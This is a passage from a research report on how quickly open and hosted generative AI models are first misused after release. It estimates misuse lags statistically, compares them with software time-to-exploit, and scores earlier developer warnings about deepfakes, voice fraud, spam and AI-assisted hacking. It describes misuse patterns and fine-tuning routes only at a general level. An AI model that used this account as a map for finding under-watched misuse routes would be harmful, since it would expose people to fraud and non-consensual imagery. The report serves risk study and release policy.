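| GPT-4o mini | hosted | 18 July 2024 | AkiraBot spam, September 2024 | 45 to 74 | moderate |
| Jemine's voice-cloning code | open | by 25 June 2019 | none on record | at least 2,720 | – |
| CTRL | open | by 10 November 2019 | none on record | at least 2,582 | – |
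| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | open | November 2022 | none on record | at least 1,466 | – |
| XTTS, Bark and Tortoise | open | by April 2024 | none on record | at least 949 | – |
| Six video generators | open | by 8 October 2025 | none on record | at least 423 | – |
| VibeVoice-Realtime | open | 3 December 2025 | none on record | 367 | – |
| DALL-E 2 | hosted | April 2022 | no sexual deepfakes at scale on record | at least 1,680 | – |

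The minimum lags are counted up to 5 December 2026. CTRL is a language model from the software company Salesforce. Solaiman and colleagues mention it as a contemporary of GPT-2. VibeVoice-Realtime is the speech generator that Microsoft released after it withdrew the larger one. The six video generators are AnimateDiff-Lightning, CogVideoX, Cosmos, Mochi 1, SeedVR2 and Stable Virtual Camera. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families, including these six. On every site where the researchers could count both sexual and other content, the six accounted for a smaller share of the sexual content than of the other content.

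A model with no recorded misuse may still have been misused, especially if it is a voice model, because voice output is so hard to trace. Nobody has searched for people harmed with SeedVR2, so misuse of it could also have gone unrecorded.

The open models LLaMA, SDXL, Stable Video Diffusion and LTX-Video (a video model popular for sexual content on Civitai) don't fit either group. People have very probably misused all four, but there is no date for a first case. Their absence from the table makes open models look somewhat safer than they are.

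### Counting the releases where nothing has happened yet

Suppose a doctor wants to know how long patients live after an operation, and half of them are still alive when the study ends. Averaging only the patients who died would give far too short a time, because it ignores how long the survivors have already lived. A patient who is alive after five years, for example, is known to have survived at least that long.

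The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, uses both groups. It moves through the lags from shortest to longest. At each lag where a misuse occurred, it multiplies the share still free of misuse by one minus the fraction of observed releases that people misused at that point:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*), over all lags *tᵢ* up to *t*

Here *dᵢ* is the number of releases first misused at lag *tᵢ*, and *nᵢ* is the number still under observation and free of misuse just before *tᵢ*. A release with no observed misuse counts in *nᵢ* for as long as it has been observed, then drops out without counting as a misuse.

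The calculation below covers twenty open releases, seven with known misuse and thirteen without. It leaves out the hosted models, which are too few to estimate separately, and DeepNude, which its creators built for abuse. It also excludes Stable Diffusion 1.x and the face-swapping code, because their misuse probably began before release and the method counts only from the release date. Where a lag is given as a range, the calculation uses the longest value.

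| Lag in days | Model misused | Still under observation | Multiply by | Share free of recorded misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wan 2.1 | 20 | 19/20 | 95% |
| 11 | VibeVoice | 19 | 18/19 | 90% |
| 20 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18 | 17/18 | 85% |
| 34 | StyleGAN | 17 | 16/17 | 80% |
| 87 | HunyuanVideo | 16 | 15/16 | 75% |
| 448 | GPT-2 | 8 | 7/8 | 66% |
| 523 | GPT-J | 7 | 6/7 | 56% |

Between days 87 and 448, the number of models under observation falls from 15 to 8 because VibeVoice-Realtime and the six video generators drop out. Each later misuse therefore lowers the share more than each early one did.

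The median lag is the point where the share of models with no recorded misuse falls to 50 per cent. This list has no median because the share never falls below 56 per cent. Vague dates don't explain this result. If people had misused GPT-2 and GPT-J within a year of release, the final share would be 65 per cent, because more models with no recorded misuse would still have been under observation at that point. Counting Stable Diffusion as a lag of two days would lower the final share to 54 per cent.

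The choice of releases matters much more.

| Releases included | Share free after 523 days | Median lag |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty | 56% | none |
| Without the three weak cases | 66% | none |
| Without the six quiet video generators | 48% | 523 days |
| With the four undated models counted as misused within 87 days | 47% | 523 days |
| Only the seven misused models | 0% | 34 days |

The same dates can give a median of a month, a year and a half, or no median at all. The usual formula for sampling error gives a margin of about 27 percentage points on either side of the 56 per cent, but even that assumes a random sample, and these releases were included because somebody wrote about them. The table describes twenty cases and can't support a general law about open models.

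Most open models attract little use of any kind. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) counted the fine-tuned versions of 4,121 open models and found that 52 of them, or 1.26 per cent, accounted for 80 per cent of all the versions. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models accounting for 80 per cent. If the calculation included every open model, the share with no recorded misuse would stay close to 100 per cent for years, but that share would be a poor guide for the developer of a model likely to be among the most used.

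The estimate also assumes that models that drop out of observation early are as likely to be misused later as those that stay in. This is doubtful here because the models observed longest without a recorded misuse are mostly old text and voice models, whose misuse is the hardest to trace.

### Are lags getting shorter?

At first sight, the lags have become much shorter. The median lag is at most 448 days for the three misused models from 2019 to 2021, and about 16 days for the four from 2024 onwards.

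Most of that difference could appear even if nothing had changed, because only the older models have been out long enough to produce long lags. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had been out for 86 days on 5 December 2026, so no model released with it or after it could show a longer lag by then. A model from the same month that people first misuse in 2028 would be missing from the list.

A fairer comparison uses the share of releases that people misused within a fixed period, such as 90 days, and includes only releases observed for at least that long. This rule excludes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best-documented recent case, because it had been observed for only 86 days. Including it would count a recent misuse before releases from the same weeks with no known misuse had been observed for the full 90 days.

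Of the seven open releases from 2019 to 2022, people misused two (StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.x) within 90 days, and possibly a third (GPT-2), which is 29 to 43 per cent. GPT-J was probably first misused later, and CTRL, Jemine's code and Stable Diffusion 2.0 have no misuse on record. Of the ten qualifying releases from 2024 onwards, people misused three (HunyuanVideo, Wan 2.1 and VibeVoice) within 90 days, which is 30 per cent. These figures exclude the three speech models in Coqui's library because they could belong to either period.

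This comparison gives no sign that lags are shrinking, but it is a weak test. The evidence for all three recent misuses is weak. Without the six video generators that had no misuse counted, the recent share would be three out of four. One more or one fewer case would move either percentage by at least ten points.

The kinds of model have also changed, with the long early lags coming from text models and most of the short recent ones from video models. Sexual imagery has had very short lags since the first face-swapped videos in 2017, and lags of a few days can't shrink much further. Convincing evidence that lags are getting shorter would have to come from text, voice or code, where they had more room to shrink, but those three together have only a handful of dated cases.

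### Demand, quality and simple interfaces

Existing demand seems to explain the fastest cases. People wanted fake pornography long before image generators existed, and they already exchanged tools and requests on forums. When a new model appeared, people on those forums already had a use for it. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* describes similar communities moving from image generators to video generators.

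But demand alone is not enough for misuse to appear. Spam and phishing were huge businesses in 2019, yet OpenAI's monitors found only talk of using GPT-2 for them. The public wanted sexual images as much when Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out as it had with the first version, but hardly anyone used 2.0 to make them. Demand can also depend on timing, as with the Biden robocall, which had a purpose only near an election.

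A model also has to be good enough for the task. A profile picture has to look real at a glance. The business student's essays had to get a pass mark, and he read every sentence before he kept it. A spammer needs thousands of messages that are usable without checking. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues judged that it was still difficult to make GPT-2 produce convincing template messages consistently without a good deal of human oversight. GPT-2 was therefore useful to the student but of little use to a spammer, who needed reliability more than an occasional good paragraph.

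Two cases fit this badly. The smallest GPT-2 was good enough to write Weiss's fake comments on Medicaid in October 2019, but no known abuser copied him in the following months. Mochi 1 was good enough to account for 13.6 per cent of the non-sexual video models that Kamachee and colleagues counted on Civitai and its archive, but it accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the sexual ones.

The idea that simple interfaces shorten the lag has more support from the broad surveys than from the first cases. Marchal and colleagues found that most of the reported misuses they studied relied on easily accessible tools and needed little technical skill. Many of the voice-cloning services that Recorded Future (2023) examined were free, and the others rarely cost more than $5 a month. The GPT-2 student, the operator of the GPT-3 bot and the 4chan users who tried ElevenLabs all used tools like these.

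Misuse can appear quickly even when a model is hard to use. Stable Diffusion and Wan 2.1 both required a suitable computer and some technical knowledge at first, yet people put them to sexual use within days. A first misuse needs only one capable person, and among the many thousands who download a popular model there is usually somebody who can run it. An easier interface matters more for how many people follow and whom they target, and may have almost no effect on the lag.

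### Cheap fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, the method behind the LoRA files on Civitai, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, they contain 65,536 numbers between them, about 0.4 per cent as many. A hobbyist can train that on a home computer and share it as a small file.

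*Deepfakes on Demand* argues that cost and poor control kept most open image models from being widely fine-tuned before 2024. It counts almost 1,000 LoRA variants of the image generator Flux by January 2025. Wan 2.1 fits this account, since its first pornographic LoRAs appeared within about a day of its release. Fine-tuning also matters for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) names modified open image generators as the most common tools for making them.

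Fine-tuning explains less about the first misuse of a model. Users could make a fake face with StyleGAN, or a fake picture of a film star with Stable Diffusion, without fine-tuning either model. DreamBooth had also made it practical to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a private person's face by the autumn of 2022. Stable Diffusion 2.0 fits this explanation worst. Users could have restored the missing sexual content by fine-tuning, but very few did, because the first version already did what they wanted.

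### Substitutes and marginal risk

A substitute of that kind is central to the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing in six steps. An analyst first states the threat, including who would carry it out and how, then describes the risk that exists without open models, and then the defences already in place. The analyst next looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily new defences could deal with the addition, and sets out the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show an added risk.

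The evidence that open models aid misuse is stronger for intimate images than for software vulnerabilities. People could already fake intimate images with Photoshop and simple face-swapping programs, and they had used one Telegram bot to make more than 100,000 sexualised pictures of women. Open models made this easier because users could adapt them to a particular person and then share the adapted models with people who had no skill. Some run on a phone, so limiting their spread is hardly feasible. For vulnerabilities, attackers already had programs that search software for flaws automatically, and defenders could use the new models too. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this search with open models.

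The framework suggests that lags can be long because someone with a tool that works has little reason to learn a new one. This fits Stable Diffusion 2.0 and probably Mochi 1. Safeguards are an unlikely reason for Mochi's tiny share of sexual models, because Genmo, its developer, reported no filtering of sexual training data, no safety tests and no licence term against intimate deepfakes. People who wanted sexual video had HunyuanVideo and then Wan. Substitutes may also explain why spammers ignored GPT-2, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that writing the message was never the hard part.

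Three cases don't fit this pattern well. Whoever made the Katie Jones profile could have stolen a photograph for free, but very probably used a generated face within five weeks of StyleGAN's release. HunyuanVideo was an obvious substitute for Wan, but members of the Telegram channel admired Wan immediately because it handled more complicated movement. The thief in South Korea had several other models to choose from, some of which appear in the recovered files.

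In all three cases, switching took little money or effort. ThisPersonDoesNotExist provided faces for free, and they had the small advantage of being untraceable. An attacker using Artex could change models by editing a setting. When switching is this easy, even a slight improvement in quality or price is enough to attract abusers, but a new model has to offer much more if switching takes days of work, as adapting Stable Diffusion 2.0 would have.

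If that is right, a short lag is poor evidence of a high marginal risk. Attackers adopted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash within three weeks partly because it was so easily interchangeable with similar models, and they could probably have carried out much the same thefts without it. Conversely, a model that makes a new kind of harm possible may go unused for a year because nobody has yet built the other tools the harm requires.

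The answer also depends on whether an open release is compared with existing technology or with a hosted release of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues allow either. Stable Diffusion added a good deal of risk by both standards, since Photoshop took skill and DALL-E 2 blocked the requests. V4.1-Flash may have added little compared with its own hosted version, which the thief probably used. The Kapoor framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits and can't account for unforeseen dangers.

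### What software security measures better

Security researchers use a similar measure, time to exploit, which is the time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first attack that uses it. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, measures it from the day the software's maker releases a fix. Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023, according to *SC Media's Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. *Help Net Security's Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025. A negative average means that attacks typically began before there was a fix, as misuse of Stable Diffusion probably began before its official release.

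VulnCheck, a company that keeps a list of flaws known to have been exploited, reports a much longer lag. Its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a median of 120 days for 2025 and 80 days for the first half of 2026, measured from when a flaw appears in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The two sources' figures for 2025, −7 days and 120 days, use different starting points and different collections of flaws. The first is also an average, which is more sensitive than a median to a few attacks that began long before the fix.

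Garrity's figures also show why a fixed window is useful. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days, against 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025 (apparently also half-yearly counts). The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from about 29 to 23 per cent. The median lag fell too, but it includes every flaw first exploited in the period, however old, so it can fall because attackers are turning to fewer old flaws, even if they are not getting faster. Garrity warns that the newest figures will rise as more evidence comes in, and the same problem affects the September 2026 models.

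Kapoor and colleagues judged that automated searches for vulnerabilities pose a low marginal risk, and the data offer one check on that judgment. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, close to the overall rate of 1.4 per cent. However, well-meaning people reported most of these flaws, so they are weak evidence of what attackers found for themselves. The flaws also predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn.

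Time to exploit is still much better defined than the lag for a generative model. Each flaw has a catalogue number and a public date. An attack has to use a particular flaw, so evidence of the attack usually identifies the flaw, whereas a forged picture or phishing email seldom identifies the model that made it. Researchers can also put deliberately vulnerable computers on the internet and record who attacks them, but no similar trap would show which model someone is running at home. VulnCheck used such computers to observe attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026.

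The catalogue also includes flaws that nobody attacks, so Garrity can calculate that about 1.4 per cent were exploited, and one more dramatic case doesn't change the result much. There is no comparable catalogue of generative models with misuse recorded for each entry, and adding or removing six video generators changed whether there was a median at all.

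## Did anyone foresee the misuses that appeared?

Researchers named most of the main kinds of misuse in advance, often in documents that developers published with their models. They were much worse at predicting when a misuse would appear, how common it would become and which kinds would matter most. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it warned about fake news and spam, but the best-documented early misuse was a student's use of the model for coursework. Researchers who surveyed the dangers of AI in early 2018 had already seen face-swapped pornography, but worried mainly about what it meant for video evidence.

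### How to score a warning

A predicted misuse can appear with the model that the warning was about, appear only with later models, or remain unrecorded. "Unrecorded" means that none of the cases described so far fits the prediction. The misuse may still have happened, since much misuse never becomes public. A misuse that no one predicted can also appear.

A warning can identify the right kind of misuse and still be wrong about its timing, scale or importance relative to other misuses. These need separate scores because developers, for example, need accurate timing to decide how long to wait between releases but an accurate ranking of importance to decide which filter to build first.

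A vague warning is easy to count as a correct prediction. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or faked social-media content, and spam and phishing. Whether the warning about impersonation came true with GPT-2 depends on what counts as impersonation. If openly automated accounts count, it did, because Fagni and colleagues found ten bots that used GPT-2 to imitate particular people. If a program has to pass for a human, the first good case is the GPT-3 bot on Reddit in 2020. If someone has to lose money to a false identity, a clear case is the romance scam that OpenAI described in 2026. The announcement also included "other applications we can't yet anticipate", which no outcome could contradict.

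A forecast with a probability and a deadline leaves less room for argument. One common measure, the Brier score, is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in February 2019 one forecaster had given a 90 per cent chance of a documented phishing campaign using GPT-2 within a year, and another had given 10 per cent. No such campaign is on record, so the first would score 0.81 and the second 0.01. OpenAI gave no probabilities or dates for its four misuses, so nobody can score them this way.

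A forecast with a deadline can come true without anyone being able to show it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack of this kind when they wrote, but they noted that attacks using AI are hard to distinguish from those using human labour or simple automation.

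### Warnings about text

Of the four misuses on OpenAI's list, misleading news is the most likely to have appeared with GPT-2, because Dantuluri says he used the smallest version to fill his invented news sites in 2019. There is no convincing case of the other three with GPT-2, and they appeared with GPT-3 and later models.

Essay fraud was not on the list. Solaiman and colleagues came close to predicting it in November 2019. They expected convenient websites to let many more people use language models, and one of their two examples was TalkToTransformer, the site the business student used. They also mentioned education as a field that might need to watch for signs of machine-written text, such as how long a piece took to write. But when they discussed who might misuse GPT-2, they were thinking of spammers and propagandists, and they apparently did not connect these observations.

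OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has a longer list: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and invented pretexts for tricking people into giving up information. Some of these had already happened when the paper came out in May 2020. Futurism had published its interview with the student by late April, and Weiss had published his experiment with fake Medicaid comments in December 2019.

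The same paper reported "no successful deployments" of language models by people on the forums that OpenAI monitored. It concluded that the threat from attackers with low or moderate skill was "not immediate", though a large improvement in reliability could change this. GPT-3 was itself a large improvement, and the Reddit bot that used it appeared later the same year. By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse the model.

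OpenAI therefore seems to have expected misuse of GPT-2 sooner than it came, noticed the error, and then expected misuse of GPT-3 later than it came. The correction was reasonable given what the monitors had seen, but they had been watching people discuss a weaker model that was harder to use.

The paper's argument about reliability also applied poorly to spam. The paper argued that even if a disinformation bot wrote sensibly 99 per cent of the time, a person would still have to filter out the other 1 per cent, which would limit the size of the operation. That is true for someone who has to keep up a false identity, because one absurd message could expose it, but filtering matters much less to a spammer. If 1 per cent of AkiraBot's messages to 80,000 websites had been nonsense, 800 small businesses would have received a strange advertisement and the other 79,200 would have received the intended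 one.

In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), the terrorism researchers at Middlebury who had tested GPT-2 on extremist writing warned that imitations of GPT-3 without filters or other safeguards would be efficient and cheap for extremists to use. GPT-4chan partly fits this prediction. It was an unfiltered model, probably built on GPT-J, that produced racist posts in bulk in 2022, but its maker was a YouTuber rather than an extremist group trying to recruit people.

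### Warnings about faces, voices and code

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so their forecast extended to February 2023. Their best prediction was about fake faces. They showed a row of generated portraits, each more realistic than the last, and wrote that such images could help people impersonate others online or sway public opinion through social media. The Katie Jones profile appeared 13 months after publication, and Facebook removed the BL network 22 months after publication.

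They also reasoned that most people can't mimic a particular voice, but companies had begun to sell software that could learn to. The fraud against the British energy company came 13 months after their report, but nobody has established that a program made the voice. The first strong case, the ElevenLabs clips of January 2023, came just before the end of the period their forecast covered. They also predicted realistic videos of political leaders appearing to make inflammatory remarks they had never made. The doctored video of President Biden from February 2023 closely fits this prediction.

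A better-known warning about voice fraud, Ovadya and Whittlestone's *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, written in July 2019, uses voice cloning as its main example of how research can lead to harm. It names scams, political propaganda and market manipulation as likely uses. But it cites a BBC article on three suspected frauds that Symantec had reported, so it can't be credited with predicting the scams.

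Their account of how misuse develops has held up better. They say criminals must know about a capability, be able to turn it into a working tool, and find it profitable enough to keep using. Turning it into a working tool is easier if it fits into an existing scheme. They pointed out that telephone fraud was already well organised and that American callers could easily fake their numbers. From that September, users of criminal forums did discuss voice cloning mainly as an addition to faked numbers and similar tricks. The Biden robocall of 2024 also combined a cloned voice with a faked number.

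OpenAI tested its warning about code more thoroughly than the others. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), its paper on Codex, describes attempts to use the model for attacks. Codex did poorly at writing injection payloads, which are inputs that trick a database or command line into running an attacker's instructions. But it easily wrote a program to encrypt every file in a folder, which is one part of ransomware. It was worse at finding security flaws than even rudimentary programs that check code against fixed rules.

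The researchers concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", but that more powerful models would bring advances. They expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding flaws that depend on a program's purpose, such as letting the wrong person approve a payment. The forecast was good, though its prediction about capability has come true more clearly than its prediction about harm. AI was giving real attackers meaningful help by 2025, and researchers have found many software flaws with it, but attackers have exploited few of those flaws.

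The Codex paper raised concerns about malware that keeps rewriting itself so that antivirus programs looking for known patterns miss it. None of the cases described so far involves such malware. The researchers also thought that usage limits and monitoring could manage the threat for a while but might not keep up as models improved. Both measures depend on controlling access, and many attackers in 2026 got around those controls by using open models, resellers or stolen keys.

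A year after the Codex paper, OpenAI was still cautious about prediction. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* that the safety impacts of such models "are not yet known or remain to be explored". They proposed a method for finding hazards that included testing how complex an instruction a model can carry out compared with a person. The method makes no predictions to check against later events, but their statement fairly described what anyone knew at the time.

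### Warnings about sexual images

Brundage and colleagues held their workshop in Oxford in February 2017, nine months before the first deepfakes forum opened on Reddit. They describe the forum's videos, which appeared while they were writing their report, as an early sign that people might stop trusting video, and suggest that Reddit's crackdown probably slowed the spread of the technique. They do not discuss the women in the videos. The report's chapter of scenarios lists 19 kinds of attack, including a swarm of drones and an explosive hidden in a cleaning robot, but none is sexual.

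A workshop held before the forum existed understandably did not predict the pornography, but giving it low priority afterwards is harder to excuse, since it was then the main use of the software.

By 2022, developers of image generators knew about this demand. OpenAI published a system card for DALL-E 2, a document describing the model's risks and safeguards. According to *DALL·E 2*, a summary in the newsletter Year 2049, the card's risk headings included explicit content and "harassment, bullying, and exploitation". A passage in the AI Incident Database warns that without sufficient guardrails, such models could produce "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content", but this is so broad that it was unlikely to be wrong.

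OpenAI also made a more useful prediction in the card. A press article in the AI Incident Database quotes its concern that the preview could lead others to invest in related technology, even if the preview itself did no harm. Four months after DALL-E 2 appeared, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion and named DALL-E 2 as one of its influences. People then used Stable Diffusion to make the kind of sexual images that OpenAI had tried to prevent.

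Stable Diffusion came with a model card that describes the model's intended uses and limits. Its list of misuses, in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1*, includes impersonating people without their consent and "sexual content without consent of the people who might see it". The second item concerns the consent of viewers rather than of the person depicted. A fake nude of an actress probably falls under impersonation, but the list does not name it. According to a note in a copy of the card on Hugging Face, the section came from the card for DALL-E Mini, a different image generator, so it is weak evidence of what the developers expected people to do with Stable Diffusion.

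The licence was more direct about children. Its terms, reproduced in AlphaNeural's *"Attachment A" from Stable Diffusion's original license*, forbid using the model to exploit or harm minors in any way. This shows that the developers had thought of this kind of harm before offenders' use of AI became a subject of public reports in 2023, though a prohibition isn't quite a forecast, because a lawyer may include things that nobody expects to happen.

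| Subject of the warning | Predicted misuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general, 2018 | Impersonation with generated faces and voices | appeared within the five-year horizon |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Misleading news | appeared with GPT-2, if Dantuluri's account is right |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Faked social-media content, spam | appeared only with later models |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Essay fraud | had already appeared with GPT-2 |
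| GPT-3, 2020 | Abuse of governmental processes | not yet recorded, apart from Weiss's demonstration |
| Codex, 2021 | Help with hacking | appeared only with later models |
| Codex, 2021 | Malware that rewrites itself | not yet recorded |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | Explicit and harassing images | appeared at scale with another developer's model |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Impersonation without consent | appeared with the released model |
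| No warning | Face-swapped pornography, 2017 | appeared without being named |
| No warning | Student essays written with GPT-2 | appeared without being named |

The last two rows depend on which documents one checks, since somebody may well have predicted either misuse in a blog post or at a conference. The table covers prominent warnings, which are the ones people are most likely to remember because they came true.

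### What the forecasters thought later

Two retrospectives discuss how accurate the early warnings were. OpenAI published one in March 2022, after almost two years of running GPT-3 as a hosted service. Jack Clark, who had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, wrote the other in his newsletter in June 2024.

OpenAI wrote that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most". It had designed its rules and detection tools mainly around misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. It then found people using its models to promote dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies. OpenAI listed these among the misuses it had either not anticipated or not expected to be so common, but did not say which were which.

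Medical spam belongs to the second group, since OpenAI named spam as a possible misuse in 2019 but misjudged its importance. Racist role-play is harder to classify. It is the kind of abusive content on the GPT-2 list if a user directs the results at somebody. Results that the user keeps private break OpenAI's rules but don't deceive or harass anyone, so they aren't misuse in the sense used here.

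In *Import AI 375*, Clark judged that every malicious use on the GPT-2 list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with smaller effects than he and his colleagues had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models was probably people producing low-grade content to make money, which he and his colleagues had not foreseen.

Clark is right about large-scale misuse, but the first cases came sooner than his summary suggests. Dantuluri's news sites may have been running within months of the announcement, and the GPT-3 bot was posing as a human on Reddit less than two years after it. A list of malicious uses also arguably didn't need to include low-grade content. A website full of dull machine-written articles may be a nuisance without defrauding anyone, and Clark himself does not call it malicious.

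| Subject of the warning | Kind of misuse | Timing | Scale | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general, 2018 | mostly right | right for faces, too early for hacking | no figure to test | sexual abuse far too low |
| GPT-2, 2019 | right, but missed essays | too early | too high | politics too high |
| GPT-3, 2020 | right | too late | no figure to test | medical spam too low |
| Codex, 2021 | right so far | right | no figure to test | no ranking to test |

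The timing score for GPT-2 depends on what the forecasters later admitted. The announcement gave no date, but Clark recalls that they saw the misuses as "imminent and significant". Nine months after the announcement, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that threats from less skilled people were "not as immediate as we previously thought". Without those statements, OpenAI could have claimed that all four of its predictions were correct.

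Clark gives two reasons for the errors. First, he and his colleagues had asked "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology", but few organisations had OpenAI's skills and money, and most people who misuse a model need something much simpler to operate. Second, the team had done too few experiments. Clark found its comparison of generated and real news helpful, but the team had no similar study to support its claim about impersonation. The Codex warning was based on direct tests and held up well, which is some evidence that he is right about the need for experiments.

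Solaiman and colleagues expected somebody to build a simple public tool for generating text in bulk, and compared it with an application that had let unskilled users swap faces. They called such a tool a substantial threat but found it hard to predict when one would appear.

The two retrospectives are not independent reviews. Brundage led the 2018 report, helped write the GPT-2 announcement and was the first-listed author of OpenAI's retrospective. Clark worked on the 2018 report, the GPT-2 announcement and the GPT-3 paper. Several of the warnings in the tables therefore come from one circle of people, so their agreement adds little evidence. Both retrospectives admit mistakes, so self-interest is not an obvious problem, but an outsider might have graded the same predictions more harshly.

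Clark remembers sceptics in 2019 who dismissed the cautious release of GPT-2 as "weird marketing for a trinket". They were closer to the truth than OpenAI about the harm that GPT-2 itself would do. They were wrong if they also meant that language models would stay harmless, but their dismissal, like a vague warning, is hard to check against what happened.

### Did the warnings help?

DALL-E 2 offers the best case for forecasting. OpenAI knew that people had used face-swapping software to make sexual deepfakes, expected them to want the same from an image generator, and built its safeguards accordingly. Early users had made more than three million images by 18 May 2022, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and there is still no record of sexual deepfakes at scale from the model. Restricted access weakens this evidence, but a few users out of thousands would have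 been enough to produce a first case.

This prediction required little imagination, because sexual deepfakes had been common for over four years and a new tool made them easier to create. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues argue that the misuse of open video models was foreseeable for much the same reason. A forecaster who had asked what people were already doing with older tools would have predicted sexual images, spam and cheating, and would have ranked all three above long political articles. Brundage and colleagues were right that AI would expand existing threats, but they applied this principle mostly to hacking, terrorism and propaganda.

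Stable Diffusion's developers foresaw much of its misuse but still published the weights, with a filter that users could switch off. The model card and licence prohibited impersonation and harm to children, but users could ignore these prohibitions.

The main evidence that forecasts misdirected effort is OpenAI's account of GPT-3. OpenAI expected people to use the model to write long misleading articles, as earlier propagandists had done by hand, so it capped the length of the output. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material could be the greater risk. It also admitted that it had responded more slowly to some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 had a similar weakness, because staff watched the forums of people they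 feared and were not looking for misuse by someone like a business student.

OpenAI's work on propaganda may still have been worthwhile. Propaganda could have done far more damage than bad essays, and it is reasonable to prepare for a severe harm even if a milder one is more likely. OpenAI later found influence operations among its users, though few reached many real people. Limiting output length also took little effort to try and was easy to reverse. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether it would have caught the medical spam sooner if it had put less work into politics.

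Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "attention hazard" for research that draws criminals' attention to a useful idea. Talk of misusing GPT-2 rose with press coverage and then faded, and the student got his idea from an article about someone else's GPT-2 essay. A developer that takes a warning seriously may also prevent the misuse, which makes the prediction look mistaken. OpenAI's predictions about DALL-E 2 would look poor if judged only by what people did with that model.

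Misjudging when misuse will appear matters most when a developer delays a release so that people can prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes one purpose of releasing only the smallest GPT-2 at first, which was to give people time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and get used to such models. OpenAI had identified the right dangers, but its staged release ended after nine months, well before most of them appeared.

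### Forecasts since 2024

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Sora System Card* warned that the company's video generator could lead to "misuse of likeness or the generation of misleading or explicit video content". By the end of February 2025, members of a Telegram channel for non-consensual pornography were praising HunyuanVideo and sharing a clip made with Wan. Other companies made both of these video models, so the cases count only if the warning was about video generators in general. On that reading, it very probably came true within three months. OpenAI had likewise described a danger of DALL-E 2, a hosted model with safeguards, that first became serious with another developer's open model.

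OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, from September 2025, again named the use of people's likenesses without consent and misleading videos as risks. By 20 November, Grok users were asking it to undress women in photographs. That fits the general concern, but the pictures came from another company's system, not Sora. A fair test of the forecast would need a dated Sora 2 clip of a real person who had not agreed to it. OpenAI hosts the model, so its records could show when the first such clip appeared.

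AI-assisted hacking rose in autumn 2026, the direction suggested by Murray and colleagues' 2025 estimates. Their model also depends on the number of attackers and how often each one tries, but the British and American warnings that autumn gave neither figure.

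## What can a staged release learn while it waits?

Developers may release a model in steps to watch what people do with the version already available, give defenders time to prepare, test their own safeguards, or postpone harm. Only watching for misuse depends directly on how long misuse takes to appear, because a wait can't reveal misuse that starts after it ends. Researchers can find out in a few weeks whether readers believe machine-written news, even if nobody has yet published any to deceive people. A bank can repair its software during months without an attack. And if a model would cause some harm every month, releasing it six months later avoids six months of that harm, unless people use something similar in the meantime.

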